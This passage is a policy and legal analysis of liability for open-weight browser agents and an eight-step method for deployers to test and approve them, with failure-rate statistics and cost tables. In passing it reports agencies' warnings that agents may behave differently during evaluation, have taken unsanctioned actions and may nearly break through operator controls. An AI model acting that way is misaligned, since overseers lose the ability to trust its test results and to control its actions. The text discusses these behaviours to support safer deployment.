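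Disclaimers do not protect a developer against these claims, because the directive forbids any contract term that limits liability to the injured person. A label can help slightly, since a court deciding whether a product is defective looks at the safety that people are entitled to expect and may consider the product's presentation and instructions. But under the recitals, warnings alone, such as calling an agent "experimental", cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

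A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore make it easier for a victim to win a later damages claim.

The directive's main gap is in the kinds of loss it covers. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes, or for purely financial loss. This excludes many of the mistakes a browser agent is likely to make, such as booking the wrong week or paying the wrong person. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

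### How far "as is" clauses hold

The disclaimers in MIT and Apache 2.0 protect a developer best against a business that got the software for free. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales, lets a seller exclude implied warranties with the words "as is". Courts may apply the same approach to software. A company that downloaded an agent for free and then sued because it performed badly would probably lose.

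Negligence is harder to disclaim. American courts generally require clear wording before they excuse a party from liability for its own negligence, and many refuse to excuse gross negligence. California's Supreme Court refused to do so in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which concerned a release form for a children's summer camp. The Code also presumes that a clause is unfair if it limits damages for a consumer's physical injury. German law reaches a similar result through its rules on gifts. A person who gives something away is normally liable only for intent and gross negligence, and lawyers often compare a free software licence to a gift.

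People who never accepted the licence are not bound by it. If a warehouse's agent sends a robot into a visitor, the visitor can sue the model's developer for negligence regardless of the MIT licence's terms. To win, the visitor would have to show that the developer acted unreasonably and should have foreseen the danger. A clear warning in the model card would help the developer. American courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses when the parties had no contract.

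A deployer cannot rely on a developer's disclaimer to avoid responsibility. EU consumer law limits a business's power to exclude liability for failing to do what it promised, and the business cannot get around this by citing a licence its customers have never seen. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

### State laws, federal proposals and export controls in the United States

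California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophes, not everyday errors. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Many open agent models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
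| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and report on new models | Publish a safety framework |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law exempts open weights. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers an open release. The definition excludes access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for selected testers could qualify, but a public download that anyone may put into a product almost certainly could not.

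Congress may replace these rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, a company could challenge the decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. As of 14 September 2026, senators were still negotiating and had published no text. The power to block a release would be useful for open weights only before publication, and it could not stop a company in Beijing from uploading a model.

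Other proposals would encourage open releases. In early September, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that AI companies get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The antitrust protection would not protect a developer from a customer's claim for damages.

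The software industry is lobbying in the same direction. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had emphasised lower costs across many sectors. The Alliance's members have an interest in cheap models, but so do their customers.

The reach of export controls depends heavily on whether the developer hosts the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded. American export rules also generally exclude software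 that is freely available to the public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models and exempted published weights, but in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### China's rules

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that the measures mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that does not serve that public. A company that only uploads weights may therefore have fewer duties under the measures than one that offers the same model to the public as a chatbot.

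According to Tse and colleagues, the standards body TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on stronger rules for disclosing risks, clearly defined prohibited uses and clearer security duties. A deployer could rely on these recommendations only if a law or contract supported them.

### A shop's agent places the wrong orders

Suppose a Dutch shop sells walking boots and offers customers an assistant that finds and orders pairs from its suppliers. The assistant runs on a nine-billion-parameter browser agent, which an American company publishes in January 2027 under the MIT licence as a "research preview". In the model card, the company advises against commercial use without further testing. The shop skips the testing and has software approve every confirmation request from the agent. One night the agent misreads a size chart and buys 400 pairs in the wrong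 size at €120 each, charging €48,000 to customers' saved cards.

The customers' best claim is against the shop. It took their orders and failed to deliver what they had asked for, so under EU consumer law they can demand the right boots or, if the shop cannot supply them, their money back. Most could also cancel within 14 days, as with other online purchases. If the agent charged a card for something the customer had never approved, the customer could report an unauthorised payment to the bank, which would probably try to recover the money from the shop. Neither the MIT licence nor the label affects these claims.

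A claim against the developer would almost certainly fail. The customers have lost money, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover, so a court would not need to decide whether the release was commercial. The customers could try to prove negligence under Dutch law, but the developer had told companies to test the agent and the shop ignored that advice. The warning protects the developer mostly because it makes the shop look careless.

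The shop could try to recover its loss from the developer, but a court would probably uphold the MIT licence's disclaimer between two businesses when one gave the software away, unless the developer had acted with intent or gross negligence. If the shop had paid a host for a service with a guarantee of accuracy, it could claim under that contract instead. Its insurance might also cover the loss, if the policy includes mistakes by software.

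Regulators would have less to do. The shop probably became the provider of an AI system, as well as its deployer, when it combined the model with its own harness under its own name. As provider, it must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Ordering boots is not a high-risk use, and a wrong size does not in itself breach the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act would not normally apply to a tool that the shop runs only on its own servers. Such a small model almost certainly falls below the thresholds in the American state laws.

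Small changes in the facts would alter the result.

| Change | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| The developer sells the model only with paid support | It loses any AI Act exemption it had as a model provider, and has a weaker case that the release was non-commercial |
| The shop sells the assistant to other shops as a program | It becomes a manufacturer with security duties from December 2027 |
| The agent deletes a customer's family photos | The customer may have a product liability claim against the shop as maker of the system, and against the developer if the release was commercial |
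| The shop lets the agent decide who may pay in instalments | It may become the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027 |

There is a good argument for making the shop pay in the original case. It chose the task, set the permissions and removed the human approval, and it could have avoided most of the loss with a spending limit. A developer that had to insure every free download against such choices might stop publishing weights. The argument is weaker when a hidden flaw in the model causes the damage, because the developer knows far more about the model's training than a boot shop could learn. The argument also assumes that the shop can pay. If the €48,000 puts it out of business, customers whose banks refuse a refund may get nothing, even though the developer could easily have paid.

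## How a deployer can approve an experimental model for production

The boot shop could have caught its agent's mistakes before they affected any customer, but the model came with advice to test it and no method for testing. A deployer in that position can divide approval into eight steps, each ending in a decision. The table applies these steps to a company that wants to use a browser agent, such as Microsoft's Fara-7B, to book hotels for business travellers.

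| Step | Input | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the weights and harness | Model files, software versions, prompt and settings | A second person rebuilds the system from the written record | Number this exact version, or find what is missing |
| 2. Define the permitted tasks | Past booking requests | Two employees separately mark the ones the agent may take | Rewrite the definition until they agree |
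| 3. Sort the actions | Everything the harness lets the agent do | Can the company undo it, and at what cost? | Allow, require approval or block |
| 4. Rebuild missing safeguards | The sorted actions and the developer's warnings | Staff try to get past each safeguard | Repair it, or remove the permission it protects |
| 5. Test on the company's own tasks | Fresh booking requests | Count failures against a limit set in advance | Go on, narrow the tasks or reject the model |
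| 6. Run without real effects | Live requests, with the last click blocked | Compare the agent's choices with those of staff | Go on, or return to step 5 |
| 7. Release to a few users | A small share of live requests | Apply the same limits to real bookings | Expand, hold or withdraw |
| 8. Monitor | Logs, complaints and corrected errors | Compare the failure rate with an alarm level | Continue, or return to the last approved version |

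The steps are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so a company that rejects a model will often do so before spending much.

### Preparing the system

To identify the exact version it is approving, the company should record a checksum for the weights (a short code calculated from the files), their numerical precision, the software versions, the prompt and the harness settings. Hugging Face lists seven compressed versions of Fara-7B. Microsoft Research gives only minimum versions for the three software packages the model needs, so two companies that follow the same instructions a year apart may run different software. The prompt gives the screen size as 1428 by 896 pixels, and a harness with another screen size could make the model click in the wrong place.

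Official advice on which tasks to permit is cautious. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler change would do instead. For example, a company that always uses the same ten hotels may need only an ordinary booking program. It is probably better to read the low-risk rule as a limit on what an agent may do alone, because the agencies also explain how people should approve high-impact actions. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most agents that spend money.

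The company can sort the agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Searching for a room is harmless, and staff can cancel a refundable booking, but nobody can recall an email or a passport number typed into the wrong website. ASD's ACSC recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. Fara-7B is trained to stop at critical points, but this does not meet that standard by itself because the model determines which points are critical. The company needs a block that works even when the model gets this wrong. Since a harness can't always tell which click completes a purchase, the company could block the payment instead, using a card that stays locked until an employee approves the booking.

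Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on the remaining safeguards in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency warns organisations not to rely only on protections built into a model or framework. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with logins that expire quickly and allow only the access its task requires. Organisations should also block network connections by default where possible, and be able to halt an agent at once.

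The company has to test these safeguards as well as install them. An employee could ask the agent to visit a site that isn't on the approved list, or press the stop button halfway through a booking and check whether an unfinished reservation remains. The company should also test for hijacking at this step, using attacks tailored to its own harness.

### How many trials are enough

Before step 5, the company should decide which failures matter and how many of each it will accept. It should set separate limits for serious errors, such as a wrong booking that nobody can cancel, and for requests for help, because an agent can avoid every serious error by never finishing a task.

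Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent takes a wrong action that is irreversible, and sees none in n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when the failure rate p is small. About 300 trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Any failures raise the number of trials needed.

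| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The company must choose a row before it starts testing. If it instead keeps running new batches of 300 until one has no failures, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 22% chance of passing within five batches.

A rule that allows no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would fail at least once in 300 trials about 45% of the time. If the company plans for 630 trials and accepts up to two failures, the same agent passes about 87% of the time, and a pass supports the same conclusion about the 1% limit.

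### Trials that resemble real use

The formula works only if the trials are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Requests from last year's records are better than invented ones because real travellers misspell cities and change their minds. Running 30 bookings ten times each produces 300 results but perhaps little more information than 30 trials, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate near 10%.

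An overall failure rate can also hide a dangerous group of tasks. If a quarter of bookings are non-refundable, 300 random trials will include only about 75 of them, and if none of those fail, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is still about 4%. A company that worries most about non-refundable bookings should run 300 trials of that type. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so no number of ordinary bookings can establish how often a hijacking attempt would succeed.

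Test results apply only to the system that was tested. Tse and colleagues advise developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change, such as a change to its training or its use of tools, rather than rely on earlier assessments. Deployers have even more changes to watch for, since a new prompt, a software update, a smaller copy of the weights or a redesigned hotel website could each alter the failure rate.

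Repeating all 3,000 trials after every change would be excessive. The company could run a small fixed set of tasks after minor changes to catch obvious damage, and run all 3,000 trials when it changes the weights, the prompt or the agent's permissions. The full test needs new tasks each time. If a programmer has adjusted the prompt until the agent passes 300 particular bookings, passing those bookings again is very weak evidence that it will pass the next 300.

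### Running without real effects, then with a few users

At step 6 the agent works on live requests, but the harness blocks and records its final click. Staff make the real bookings as usual, so the company can compare the two. This catches problems that old records don't contain, such as a hotel site that changed last week. It can't show what happens after the click, such as the agent booking the same room twice because a site responds slowly.

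ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A limited release helps with both problems because the bookings are real. If the company handles 10,000 bookings a month and gives the agent 5% of them, it gets 500 trials a month. A month without failures puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.6%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take six months without failures at that share.

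The alarm level for step 8 has to allow for chance. If the company has accepted an average of one uncorrected serious error a month, some months will have two or three even if nothing has changed. Four or more would happen by chance in only about one month in fifty, so four is a reasonable point at which to suspend the agent.

The company will learn faster if it also counts errors that a reviewer caught in time. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends tracking near-misses. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order requires the agencies to use for AI.) The paper is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it uses "near-miss" for cases where an agent almost breaks through its operator's controls. The same idea works for wrong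 hotel bookings. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, counting those too gives the company ten times as many cases to learn from.

Rolling back means restoring everything in the record from step 1, including the prompt and the harness settings. It doesn't undo bookings the agent has already made, so someone also needs a list of recent bookings and the authority to call the hotels. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, a step that is easy to skip when requests are piling up.

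### The cost of errors and the case for narrower permissions

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the number of tasks and the cost of each error. In an illustrative example, an agent handles 10,000 bookings a month and takes a wrong irreversible action in 1% of them. Each of these 100 errors costs €200. A confirmation step, in which an employee compares each booking with the request, catches 90% of the errors and leaves 10. The check takes one minute per booking, or €0.50 at €30 an hour.

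Staff can cancel refundable bookings, so all 100 irreversible errors must be among the 2,500 non-refundable ones. An employee needs five minutes to make a non-refundable booking by hand. Finally, the company could halve the error rate with further training, which would cost €4,000 a month including the new tests.

| Option | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of labour or training | Monthly total |
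|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Confirm all bookings | 10 | €2,000 | €5,000 | €7,000 |
| Confirm only non-refundable bookings | 10 | €2,000 | €1,250 | €3,250 |
| Let the agent make only refundable bookings | 0 | €0 | €6,250 | €6,250 |
| Improve the model, with no check | 50 | €10,000 | €4,000 | €14,000 |

Narrowing the agent's permissions costs less than half as much as improving the model, and it removes all the irreversible errors instead of half of them. If each error costs €200, having a reviewer confirm only the non-refundable bookings is cheaper still. If each error costs more than €500, narrowing is the cheapest option, because the ten errors the reviewer misses cost more than the extra labour that narrowing requires.

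At this volume, improving the model is never the cheapest choice, whatever an error costs and whether or not the company keeps the confirmation step. If the company handled 100,000 bookings a month, training would still cost €4,000, but the other costs would be ten times higher. For errors that cost between €80 and €920, the cheapest option would then be a better model combined with confirmation of non-refundable bookings.

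The 90% catch rate is the most doubtful figure. If reviewers get bored and catch only 60% of errors, confirming the non-refundable bookings costs €9,250 a month, and narrowing is cheaper even if each error costs €200. The company can measure the rate by adding bookings it knows are wrong to the review queue. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

The example also assumes that staff make no mistakes, which makes the narrow option look better than it is. The cost per error should include losses to travellers and hotels, because a company that counts only its own refunds will tend to spend too little on checking.

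### How published guidance compares

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the closest match to the eight steps. It covers sorting actions by impact and reversibility, human approval, phased deployment, monitoring and rollback. It also covers problems that may not arise with a hotel-booking agent, such as several agents trusting each other too readily. However, ASD's ACSC does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate in the guidance. That is understandable in advice for organisations ranging from ministries to power companies, but an organisation could run ten successful tests and believe it had followed the guidance.

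Deployers can use two documents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the main security risks, which a deployer can use at step 4 to check for forgotten threats. The newer maturity model in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* helps a company decide whether it is ready to run a given type of agent.

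In the maturity model described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a company first places its agent in one of six categories, from tools that staff adopt without permission to custom agents built in-house. It then rates its own governance from level 0, with no policies for agents, to level 3, with continuous monitoring and a way to pause them. If the governance is too weak for the agent, the company can invest in controls or cut the agent's permissions. Fara-7B running in a company's own harness would count as a custom agent, even if the company thinks of it as a free download. The maturity model gives managers a quick answer, but it rates the organisation rather than the agent, so a company with excellent monitoring could still approve a browser agent that makes bookings in the wrong city.

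NIST has so far produced less that a deployer can use directly. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary standards, shared protocols and research, but has no approval procedure. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December.

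NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026 the agent versions were still proposals, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. These documents should give a company a much fuller list of safeguards for step 4, but they concern security, and a secure agent can still make errors such as misreading a date.

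Machine learning engineers had readiness schemes long before agents. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, sets out 28 tests in four groups: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting it, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four group scores, so good monitoring cannot make up for untested data. A deployer could apply the same rule when approving an agent, since a high success rate should not make up for a stop button that doesn't work. The scheme already includes limited releases and rollback. But it is designed for teams that train their own models, and a company that has only downloaded weights can't run many of the data tests. It also has no category for irreversible actions, because most models of the time only made predictions, which other software acted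 on.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adapts a scale from the space industry. A project moves from level 0, an idea, to level 9, deployment, with a review and a short document at each level. A developer who replaced "experimental" with a level on this scale would tell deployers more. But the level would describe the developer's project, so a deployer with a different harness and different tasks would have to go back several levels.

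### Whether small deployers can afford it

A boot shop has no security team and may have nobody who can read a log. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews responses to NIST's questions about agent security and points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, though only one respondent, the App Association, raised this directly. NIST's planned overlays illustrate the problem because the January outline (NIST, 2026) assumed that the organisation already had a cybersecurity programme and a standard set of controls, although NIST asked for comments on the second assumption. The volume of advice is also a burden. Sotiropoulos, who helped lead OWASP's work, said at its launch that there is a "cognitive tax" on giving busy teams more and more guidance.

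A small firm may be able to afford the trials. If checking each one takes three minutes at €30 an hour, 300 trials cost €450 in labour and 3,000 cost €4,500. The harness, the monitoring and the repeated tests after each change are harder to afford.

Shared test results could replace some of this work. CAISI argues that comparing how easily attackers hijack different models can help users understand the risks before they choose one. A small firm could use such comparisons to rule out the most easily hijacked models without running its own tests. ASD's ACSC recommends that organisations share their evaluation results. But another company's results cover its own harness and tasks, so they are a better substitute for the first round of selection than for step 5.

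A certified host could also keep the model version fixed, maintain the sandbox and watch for new flaws, which would spread the cost of steps 1, 4 and 8 among all its customers. To be much more useful than a release label, the certificate would have to name the exact weights, the harness and the attacks an independent tester had tried. The shop would still have to define the agent's tasks and decide which purchases need approval, because the host doesn't know, for example, that boots in the wrong size are hard to return. Certification would also cost money, and large hosts could afford it more easily than small ones.

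Narrowing the model's use is the most dependable approach, because it reduces the evidence needed for approval. A shop with 200 orders a month and a 0.1% error rate would see about one error every five months, so it could take years to notice that the rate had doubled. Rather than relying on statistics, the shop can let the agent fill the basket but give it no means to pay, and have an employee check the sizes and place the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's advice to "start small" and plan for failure.

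Some small firms will find even this too much. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, quotes the agency's view that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The same standard applies to shops and banks. Lowering it would be a poor way to help a shop, because one night of wrong orders could put the shop out of business, while a bank would barely notice the same loss.
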